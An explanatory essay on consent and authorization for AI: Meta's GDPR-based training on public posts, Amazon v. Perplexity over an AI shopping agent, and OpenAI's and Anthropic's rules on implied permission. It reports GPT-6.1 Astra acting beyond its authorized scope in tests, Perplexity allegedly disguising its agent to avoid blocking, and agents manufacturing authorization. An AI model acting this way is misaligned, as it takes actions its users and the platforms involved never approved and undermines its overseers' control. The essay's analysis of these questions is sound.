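The rules on marketing by email leave more room for silence. In Britain, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 generally forbid a company to send marketing emails or texts to an individual who has not consented. An exception, known as the "soft opt-in", applies if the company meets all of these conditions:

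1. The company obtained the person's contact details from her while selling her something or negotiating a sale.
2. It advertises only its own similar products or services.
3. It gave her a simple way to refuse, free apart from the cost of sending the refusal, when it collected her details.
4. It offers her the same way to refuse in every later message.

The shop that sold the householder her lamp may therefore email her about lampshades if it gave her a clear chance to refuse at the checkout and she didn't take it. It may not email her about car insurance, or give her address to a furniture company for its own advertising. The exception would not apply if she had only browsed the shop's website. The rule came from an EU directive, so EU countries have a version of it too. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a similar exception for British charities.

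The name "soft opt-in" is misleading because the customer has not opted in to anything. The regulations more accurately treat it as an exception to the need for consent. The soft opt-in is easier to defend than Planet49's pre-ticked box because the customer already knows the seller and, if she missed the first chance to refuse, gets another with every message. If the seller guesses her wishes wrongly, she receives a few unwanted emails, which she can stop. An opt-out arrangement is much harder to defend when the first use of someone's data cannot be undone, as may be the case when a company trains an AI model on it.

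### Meta's use of public posts

Meta first told European users in June 2024 that it would train its AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts. It postponed the plan after objections from regulators, including the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU. On 14 April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May. The training would use adults' conversations with Meta's AI and what they had shared publicly, including profile pictures, comments, photographs and videos.

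Meta notified users in its apps and by email. In the email, it told Facebook users that it would use all the public information they had shared since creating their accounts. Users who disliked this could make their posts or accounts private, or keep them public and object through an online form to their use for training. The Hamburg data protection commissioner and German consumer groups thought this was not enough. Loschelder (2025), a German law firm, gives 26 May as the deadline for objecting, which left users about six weeks.

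For users who missed the deadline, Meta relied on the GDPR ground called legitimate interests and did not claim that they had consented. A company may use personal data on this ground if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The consumer organization of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. It accepted that building an AI assistant adapted to regional habits was a legitimate interest. It also accepted that Meta needed the data, because it saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It thought the balance of interests favoured Meta because the posts were already public and open to search engines, Meta had taken steps to remove identifying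 details, and users could easily object.

The court's treatment of people's expectations is less convincing. Meta had submitted press releases showing that other large AI companies collect training data from the web. The judges replied that an industry's possibly abusive practices do not determine what people may reasonably expect. This is a good answer, because otherwise companies could create a convention by acting as if one existed. But the judges also held that users should have expected AI training from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, although Meta had postponed that plan. A user who heard about the postponement could reasonably have thought that Meta had dropped the plan. The Hamburg commissioner, who gave evidence, preferred 27 May 2025 as the date from which users should have expected training.

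The court found no such expectation for older posts. Few people who posted holiday photographs in 2012 had heard of AI training. The judges still allowed Meta to use these posts, largely because users could still object.

Other people appear in those posts too. If the householder's brother posts a photograph of her at a party, only he can object to its use or make it private, and she may not have an account. The court acknowledged this problem, and it also acknowledged that schools, nurseries and companies could not object for their accounts. It thought the remaining intrusion was slight enough for Meta's interest to outweigh it.

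Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies to use sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion. The ban has an exception for facts that a user publishes about herself, but she cannot waive the protection for a friend. The court nevertheless held that for untargeted AI training, the ban takes effect only once the friend asks for her data to be removed. It drew on an EU judgment about search engines, and argued that a literal reading would make training on large datasets impossible in the EU because companies often could not get consent with reasonable effort. The ruling turns one of the GDPR's strongest protections into another opt-out, for people who may not know that the post exists. A person can ask a search engine to remove a result after she finds it, but she has no comparable way to find her photograph in a training set.

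### What regulators and courts did next

The Cologne ruling is a weaker precedent than headlines suggested. The judges examined the case quickly and asked whether Meta's factual claims were more likely true than not. heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the judgment is final but that the parties can still bring full proceedings. The court said those proceedings would have to consider whether to refer its reading of Article 9 to the EU's highest court.

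Regulators mostly chose to monitor Meta's AI training instead of banning it. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) says the Hamburg commissioner opened urgent proceedings to ban training on Germans' data for at least three months. He dropped them after the Cologne ruling. The Irish regulator did not forbid the training, but ordered Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig, Germany, rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an urgent ban because the foundation had waited too long, so the court did not settle the main question. In November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, provided that people have an unconditional right to object.

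A more recent Italian decision went against Meta, but it concerned a Facebook feature that looked through private photographs on users' phones and suggested some for them to publish. News.at's *Meta muss in Italien 805 Millionen Euro Strafe zahlen* reports that the Italian regulator fined Meta 805 million euros and gave it 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask users for separate consent. The inquiry did not cover AI training, and Meta denied using the pictures for it. The two outcomes are compatible, because someone who posts a photograph publicly has at least chosen to let strangers see it, unlike someone who keeps it on her phone.

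### What changes when nobody claims consent

Calling Meta's legal ground "legitimate interests" is more honest than calling it consent. To claim consent, Meta would have had to point to something each user did. It instead had to show that its purpose was worth pursuing and that it needed the data, and the Cologne court put the burden of proving this on Meta. A company that relies on this ground cannot defend itself by saying that hardly anyone objected, because users' silence was never its justification, and its reasons must also hold for users who deleted the email unread.

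The accurate label also makes it easier to see who has been left out. A consent form for the householder's brother would not mention her, even though her face is in his photograph, whereas a balancing test has to include her interests. But a court can decide that Meta's interests outweigh hers, and she has no veto.

An opt-out may also give a person less power to stop the use than consent does. Under the GDPR, she can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, she normally has to give grounds for objecting that relate to her own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The main exception is direct marketing, which must stop as soon as she objects. Much of the Cologne court's reasoning depends on its assumption that Meta's objection form would keep a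 user's posts out of the training data, which made the form stronger than the legal minimum.

A user who does not object to Meta training AI on a 2012 holiday photograph has not consented to its use, so Meta could not treat the failure to object as permission to put the photograph in an advertisement later.

### Whether a right to object is enough

The best argument for an opt-out is that asking everyone takes a great deal of time and protects each person from very little harm. If 100 million people each spent 30 seconds on a consent screen, they would spend more than 800,000 hours in total. Most posts are trivial on their own, and a model trained on billions of them is unlikely to repeat a detail that occurs only once. The cookie experiment also gives Meta a reason to worry about an opt-in setting. If almost nobody ticks an empty box, even when many would not mind, the training data would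 come from a small and unusual group, and the model might handle regional speech and customs badly.

These points are weaker for account holders than for people who appear in other users' photographs. Meta was already sending account holders notices and emails, and it could have asked for an answer in the same notice, with two equal buttons. In the cookie experiment, a question like this produced far more acceptances than a list of empty boxes. Some users would have ignored it and Meta would have lost their posts, but mainly because it lacked their permission, not because asking was expensive. Meta may not know who the people in other users' photographs are, and they cannot use the objection form for those photographs.

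The best argument against the opt-out is that a late objection may achieve little. The court acknowledged that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that a model may memorize personal details and reproduce them. Meta told the judges that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. That reduces the harm but doesn't restore the choice the user would have had before training began. Unlike a customer who can unsubscribe from marketing emails at any time, a user who first reads Meta's email in June, after a month in hospital, can no longer object with full effect.

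This is why notice matters more for AI training than for marketing. Someone who read Meta's email, understood it and decided to do nothing has little to complain about. On Simmons's conditions she may have consented, although Meta did not need to claim that she had. The case for using her posts is quite strong. It is weaker for a user who never saw the email, particularly for posts she wrote before anyone could have expected this use, and weakest for her friends and their children. A company could reflect these differences by training first on posts from users who had confirmed that they saw the notice, and leaving out recognizable pictures of other people. Its dataset would be smaller, but it could add the remaining posts later if their owners agreed, whereas it could not reliably remove them after training.

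## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an AI shopping agent needs

A customer can let an AI agent into her account with an online shop, but the account is on the shop's computers, and the shop may not want the agent there. As when the householder's brother posts a photograph of her, one person's choices don't settle what another has agreed to. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in the US courts since November 2025.

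### How Comet shops, and why Amazon objected

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose the householder is signed in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to order a lampshade. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next on the page. Only the browser on her computer exchanges data with Amazon.

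Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed to a pause on AI shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity broke the agreement by disguising the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when a customer had turned on the Assistant, which Amazon could have used to block it.

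Amazon alleged in its lawsuit that the Assistant created security risks. Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express, said Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. Both explanations may be true, but an owner can refuse access for selfish reasons, so Perplexity's explanation would not turn Amazon's refusal into consent even if it were correct.

### Two permissions in Power Ventures

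Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law on unauthorized access that Kerr discusses, and under a similar California law. To win under the federal Act, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. "Authorization" here means permission to access the computer, which is different from a principal's authorization of an agent. The householder had clearly authorized the Assistant to shop for her, but it was less clear whether Amazon also had to agree.

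An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), suggested that it did. Power, a rival social network, had permission from Facebook users to use their accounts, but Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook, because the users controlled their data and personal pages while Facebook stored that data on its servers.

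Judge Maxine Chesney followed this reasoning on 9 March 2026. She found that the Assistant entered accounts with the customers' permission, but that Perplexity was probably breaking the law because Amazon had revoked its permission. She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit continues, barring Perplexity's agents from entering the protected areas of the store or giving others access to them. She delayed the injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two appeals judges had suspended it by 17 March.

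### The appeals court's answer

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They ruled that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, so it did not need permission under this law. They did not decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

Perplexity had argued that its computers never entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon replied that the Assistant was not a passive feature like Safari's autofill, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store.

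The judges accepted that the Assistant seemed to do more than collect data passively. But the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which they held means a person or company, so the Assistant could only be a tool. They concluded that the customer was the one using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this alone did not count as entering Amazon's servers.

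The judges were also cautious because Amazon's interpretation of the Act might have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. Courts read the Act's ambiguities against liability because it also creates crimes. The evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm was weak too. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the judges thought customers who had a poor shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

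Power Ventures remains good law. The judges observed that the court in that case assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and spent most of its analysis on authorization. A company that does access a platform's computers may therefore still need the platform's permission as well as the user's.

### What remains undecided

The judges limited their decision to the evidence before them. They did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. They also did not decide whether Amazon could win under tort law. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

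The largest gap concerns agents that run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. If the householder asks such an agent for the same lampshade, the provider's machine contacts the shop directly, so one of the main reasons for the August decision no longer applies. Yet her instruction and the shop's refusal are the same. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. The advice is sensible, but it shows the weakness of a test based on where software runs, because a company can pass the test by moving the connection to the customer's laptop, without getting anyone's permission.

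Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, but the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. The complaint alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

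At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). According to the newest report, dated 1 December, a federal judge trimmed the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

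### Whose errand the agent is running

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Zefang Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent is acting for, regardless of where its software runs. If the agent is doing what its user asked, courts would presume that the provider inherits the user's right to enter her account. The presumption would end when the provider used the session for its own purposes, and the platform would have to identify a specific access in which that happened.

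The idea comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. Someone who is given a power may use it only for the purpose it was given for. Wu cites Joel v. Morison, an English case from 1834, which made a master liable for what his servant did on the master's errand, but not for what the servant did on a "frolic" of his own.

Wu gives three arguments for the presumption. The first relies on Kerr's view that an account gives rights to its holder and narrower rights to her agents.

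Wu's second argument comes from Van Buren v. United States (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. Police rules forbade the search, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access because the rules limited only what he could use the database for. Wu argues that a customer likewise keeps her right to enter when she chooses software that the shop dislikes. The comparison is imperfect because the sergeant did not bring in another company that the database's owner had told to stay out. The Court also left open whether limits in contracts or policies can ever restrict access under the Act.

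The third argument is that a criminal law must give fair warning. A customer cannot easily tell which machine her agent runs on or whether a shop has objected to it. This argument is a good reason to protect customers but a weaker reason to protect Perplexity, because Amazon had repeatedly told the company to stop.

### An ordinary purchase and a price survey

Suppose the householder asks an agent for a white lampshade for no more than 40 dollars. The agent opens eleven product pages, compares the sizes and orders one with her saved card. The provider receives screenshots throughout, but uses them only to choose the next step. Under Wu's test, the provider inherits her right to enter, whether the agent runs on her laptop or in a data centre. Wu thinks Perplexity's case is like this, because Chesney found that Perplexity received session data in order to do what its users had asked.

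Now suppose the agent stays signed in after placing the order, opens 300 pages of lamps and furniture, and copies the prices into a database that the provider sells to other shops. The householder never asked for this, and it doesn't help her get a lampshade. The presumption still covers the order, but not the 300 extra pages. The provider has used her account to get into the shop, and it has wronged her as well, because she let it use the account only to buy a lampshade.

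A provider could also open only the eleven pages it needed and keep the prices it saw there. Because every page would serve the householder's errand, the shop might be unable to identify an access that served only the provider. The householder might still complain about what the provider did with her screenshots, but Wu would leave complaints about a user's data to privacy and consumer-protection law. His test is more useful for deciding whether a provider may enter an account than for deciding what it may keep afterwards.

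It can also be hard to tell on whose behalf a visit was made. The shop can see that someone requested 300 pages, but it cannot see the instruction behind the requests, and the customer may have just wanted to compare many lamps. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. That may satisfy a judge, but it doesn't help a shop that must decide within seconds whether to block a visitor.

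A new lawsuit against Perplexity depends on facts that outsiders cannot easily check. On 27 November two Comet users alleged that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and had not opened the Assistant. No court has ruled on the allegation. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising or to train AI models. If the allegation is true, Perplexity collected data it did not need for any task, but this would not show that the Assistant had misused anyone's Amazon account.

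### The shop's best reply

Amazon could concede that the Assistant serves its user faithfully and still object to its presence. Amazon owns the computers and opened the accounts for its customers, and a customer cannot grant a permission she doesn't have. If a gym has barred a man, a member cannot let him in by lending him her card, even if he is only running an errand for her.

Wu's presumption is most persuasive when the shop has not objected. A shop that gives a customer an account has arguably consented, by convention, to visits from people and software acting for her. But an express refusal overrides this implied consent, just as a notice on the gate overrides the custom that lets a seller approach the door. Amazon had refused Perplexity directly. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support such a clear preference. He also warns that website owners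 will claim more control than they need.

Wu answers that the shop can instead block the agent, sue for breach of contract or close the accounts of customers who break its terms. He found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any account for using the Assistant. He also notes that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon shoppers. If every platform could make an AI company liable under federal law just by objecting, Amazon would face the same threat. These are good reasons not to treat Perplexity as a hacker, but they don't show that Amazon consented, even if its objection is hypocritical.

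Wu's stronger answer is that the Assistant is the customer's tool, not a separate visitor. A shop that admits a customer generally shouldn't make her take off her reading glasses, and a website that blocked a blind customer's screen reader would be claiming too much control over how she reads her own account. Unlike reading glasses, however, the Assistant sends information about the site to Perplexity and receives directions about what to do there. It is somewhere between the glasses and the man with the borrowed gym card, and the courts have not settled how much control a shop should have over such a tool.

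An agent that hides what it is has a poor claim to implied consent, because it cannot infer acceptance from a shop that does not know it is there. But an agent that identifies itself may be blocked, and a large shop might block agents to protect its advertising. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, arguing that its access would breach the terms that customers had agreed to. Customers lose some convenience when a shop refuses an agent, but they can shop elsewhere. Walmart and Best Buy have agreed to work with Meta, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*.

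### One order, several boundaries

Suppose the householder tells her agent, which runs on its provider's computers, to send the lampshade to her brother as a present. The agent opens her address book on the shop's website and sends the provider a screenshot that includes her brother's address. This task crosses boundaries that belong to three parties: the householder, the shop and her brother.

| Whose boundary | What the agent does | What permission it has |
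|---|---|---|
| The householder's account and money | Signs in and pays | Her express consent |
| The shop's computers | Opens pages and places the order | Implied consent if the shop has not objected; none if it has refused the agent |
| Her brother's personal data | Sends his address to the provider | None from him, except what custom allows |

The agent has to justify each crossing separately. Even if it could perfectly predict what the householder wanted, that would not help it know whether the shop admits agents or whether her brother minds an AI company having his address. He can hardly complain that she gave his address to a shop for a parcel, since people do this all the time. Sending it to an AI company is much less customary, and the provider could avoid the problem by hiding addresses in screenshots unless the agent needed them.

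An AI shopping agent does not need permission from a second shop that loses the sale, because the agent has not entered anything that shop controls.

There may also sometimes be good reason to act without one party's consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that rely on access lent by users. If the platform always had to agree, it could stop people from investigating it. This argument rests on the public interest and doesn't show that the platform has agreed.

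An agent buying a lampshade has no such excuse, and it usually has an easy alternative. If a shop does not allow agents into customers' accounts but leaves its product pages open to them, the agent can compare lampshades there and send the householder a link so she can sign in and order one herself.

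## Rules that OpenAI and Anthropic give their models about unstated permission

An AI agent that orders a lampshade or tidies a mailbox must make many small decisions that its user never mentioned. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should do this. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude, dated 21 January 2026. Both documents describe aims that models can fall short of. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

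Both texts deal mainly with a model's duties to its principals. They give detailed advice about authorization but much less about other people's consent.

### Which unstated wishes count

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and calls the ranking the chain of command. OpenAI (2025) listed five levels in the October 2025 edition. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers who build apps on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines, OpenAI's weakest defaults, rank last.

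An unstated wish can override only a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. A user-level default stays in force until the user or developer explicitly overrides it.

This difference now matters more for agents, because the October 2026 revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can switch it off, but only by saying so. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi was sorry to see the change, although he consulted an AI model whose answer was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. One reason for concern is that the rule also protected outsiders. Under the 2025 wording, the model was supposed to prefer actions that cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users", and a user who can accept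 risks to her own files cannot accept them for the people she writes to.

Web pages and emails that the model opens have no authority by default. OpenAI relaxed this slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An agent cancelling a newsletter at a user's request could presumably follow the newsletter's unsubscribe instructions, but it could not obey an email telling it to forward the user's bank statements.

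OpenAI also told its models in 2025 how to fill gaps in a user's request. They should consider the purpose and context of the instruction, assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and avoid asking trivial questions. But they may pursue goals only in ways that the instructions state or logically require. If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, for example, the model may suggest what to say but may not message the colleague on its own initiative.

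The 2026 edition adds guidance on using what the model remembers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when comparing job offers, the model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. In another example, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and the model finds an old order confirmation in which she told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers it a mistake to ignore the allergy or to tell the new restaurant without asking. The user's consent to telling one restaurant for one meal does not automatically extend to another.

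The revision also covers a user who has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake without mentioning that instruction, the model should check with her first. If she asks for the cake "even though I told you not to", the model should order it, because she has explicitly changed her mind. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly than this.

### New sub-tasks, spending and irreversible steps

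OpenAI added its main principles for agents in September 2025. In the release notes, it compared the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may act only with "explicit or implicit agreement" on the permitted actions, sub-goals and costs.

The October 2025 edition required this agreement to cover which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop to ask. Side effects include spending money and using the user's data. If the task needs a wider scope, or would go much better with one, the agent must tell the user and get approval. OpenAI allowed no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's best interest. Hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating further agents need explicit authorization.

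Every scope also had to include a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The limit is a useful check on standing consent such as the householder's grocery order, which had no end date.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the agent to "go ahead and book everything" through her saved travel account. OpenAI recommends that the agent still pause to list the flights, the hotel near Canary Wharf and the local transport, propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and ask whether this is right. The user had expressly consented to spending but had not said how much, and this one question settles the amount for all the bookings.

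A product's design can also set a scope. If a user has turned on a coding tool's option to apply changes automatically, the agent may edit her code without asking about each change. OpenAI did not want scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because users might then get used to approving everything.

For steps that are hard to undo, the agent should look for a reversible alternative, make a backup or try a dry run first, and record what it did. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The agent should offer to show her the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. An agent that simply starts unsubscribing and deleting breaks the rule. Although the user asked for both things, she never said which newsletters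 she doesn't read, so the agent has to guess, and it isn't clear that her consent covers any particular one.

### What Anthropic asks Claude to infer

Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider several things that a principal may want but not state.

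Anthropic tells Claude to interpret the immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a new argument. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it need not fix them. It should also follow standards that people rarely mention, such as continuing in the programming language they are already using.

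In the bug example, Claude's guess about the programmer's goal gives it a reason to tell her something, but not permission to change more of her code. Askell and colleagues treat refusals similarly. If Claude declines a request, it may suggest a safer route to the same goal, but it should not take that route unless someone asks. They also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

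Anthropic's constitution relies on the standard of a conscientious professional, who stays within what her client has asked and authorized her to do. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's formal scope with a budget and a deadline. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for a way to ask someone its question while it continues with other work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. The constitution calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

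OpenAI's approach gives the user something definite to check, since software can compare a payment with a limit of $4,000. Anthropic's approach is better suited to tasks that nobody could specify in advance, but it is less useful to a user who wants to know beforehand exactly what Claude will do.

### Approvals that another agent passes on

Agents increasingly work in groups, so one agent may receive an approval through another. Suppose the householder's email agent asks her calendar agent about next week, and the calendar agent replies that she is happy for all her meetings to be declined. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat such a message as a report of approval rather than as approval, unless the other agent has the authority to approve the action. Claude should check the report against other information if the action matters, especially if it is harmful or irreversible. It should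 also be wary of claims of urgency or special authority.

Delegation cannot increase anyone's authority. If the householder lets the calendar agent read her diary but not change it, that agent cannot give the email agent permission to cancel her appointments.

OpenAI's rules lead to much the same result. In the 2025 edition, messages from AI assistants and tools had no authority by default, only the original user or developer could approve a wider scope, and sub-agents had to work within the original scope. According to thezvi, the 2026 edition adds that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

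These rules deal with the problem in Bolinger's example, in which a nurse misinforms a doctor about a patient's consent. An AI agent is usually better placed than the doctor, because it can message the householder and wait for her reply.

### Sorting out an inbox before a holiday

On Thursday the householder tells her agent to "sort out my inbox before my holiday". She leaves on Saturday for two weeks. The inbox holds 900 messages, including shop offers, newsletters and three invitations to meetings while she is away. Her brother has asked whether he can stay in the house, and a plumber has asked whether he can repair the boiler on Tuesday.

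The agent has access to her email and calendar, so it could archive old mail, decline the meetings, unsubscribe her from mailing lists and answer the two messages. Neither company addresses this exact request, so the table applies their general rules.

| Step | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old mail | Probably allowed, since it is an ordinary part of the task and easy to reverse | Probably allowed, if travel documents stay easy to find | Which messages she considers finished |
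| Decline meetings | Ask first, because this is a new sub-task with effects on other people | Ask first, unless her earlier messages make her wishes clear | Whether she plans to join any of them by phone |
| Unsubscribe from lists | Show her the lists first | No specific rule; Claude must judge how much she wants changed | Whether she wants less email for good or only a tidy inbox now |
| Send replies | Get her agreement first, because sending email is a side effect | Prepare drafts, and ask before making a promise for her | What the recipients should know about who wrote the reply |

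Her holiday is some evidence that she will miss the meetings, but people sometimes join calls from abroad. The agent can reverse a declined invitation in seconds, but the organizer may already have given her place to someone else.

The agent can follow both texts without asking dozens of questions. It can archive the old offers on Thursday and send her one message listing the three meetings and the newsletters she hasn't opened for months, with drafts of the two replies. She can approve everything except the meeting she wants to join. If she doesn't answer before her flight, the agent should leave the drafts unsent and the invitations open, which is inconvenient but lets her accept an invitation from the airport.

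The replies also affect her brother and the plumber. By writing to her, they gave implied consent to receive an answer, because people understand that an email invites one. But if the agent accepts the plumber's offer without asking her, he may lose a morning's work by coming to an empty house. If the agent tells every correspondent that she is abroad until the 20th, a stranger could learn that her house is empty and break in. The pad Thai example suggests that the agent should ask before passing on a detail it found in her mail.

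OpenAI's 2025 rule on side effects required the agent to consider disruption to third parties such as a plumber. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be considerate towards people who are not its principals, and not to deceive anyone it deals with, even with a white lie. Under that rule, Claude could not decline a user's meeting by inventing a dental appointment.

These rules do not require the recipients' consent before the agent sends anything, or settle whether the householder's brother should be told that an AI system read his message and wrote the answer. He might not care if he only asked about the spare room, but if he wrote about his divorce, he might well feel that he had confided only in his sister. She can authorize the agent to read her mail, but that doesn't show that her brother agreed to it.

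### Whether a model can judge its own permission

Both companies tell their models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its words. But the model has to decide what the spirit is, and so how far its own permission extends. An agent keen to finish might reason that the householder wants a working boiler, so "sort out" covers accepting the plumber's offer. This would be manufactured authorization, permission an agent reads into weak evidence because it wants or needs to proceed. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the spec, thezvi regards following implicit requests as necessary but risky in more capable systems.

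OpenAI's rule about staying in scope has no exceptions, but the agreement that sets the scope can be implicit, so the model may still have to infer where the scope ends. A written budget or deadline leaves much less to infer than a phrase like "sort out".

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes recognized an action as out of scope but went ahead, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second excuse relies on a literal reading of the rules, so telling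 models to read instructions more literally would not remove the problem.

OpenAI accepts some risk because literal obedience fails in cases that users did not foresee, where a capable model could help most. Its example of a misunderstanding is an agent that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Yet the revised Model Spec, as thezvi quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that she will regret it, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as her decision. Dworkin made the same objection to hypothetical contracts.

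Anthropic also prefers judgment to detailed rules in most cases. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argue that rules cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They also worry that a model taught a narrow rule, such as recommending professional help even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

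To limit the risk, Anthropic tells Claude to watch for motivated reasoning when it meets an obstacle and to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. Claude may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than bypassing a limit. This is good advice, but it relies on the same judgment that the criticism calls into question. Training doesn't remove the tension either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

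The case for an agent using its judgment is strongest when this leads it to do less than its instructions literally allow, such as leaving the files on the desktop alone, but much weaker when the agent guesses at someone's purpose to justify an action she never mentioned. If the householder's agent thinks she would want the boiler repaired, it can put the plumber's question at the top of Thursday's message, where she will see it before she leaves.

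## Standing permissions and automated approval in Claude Code

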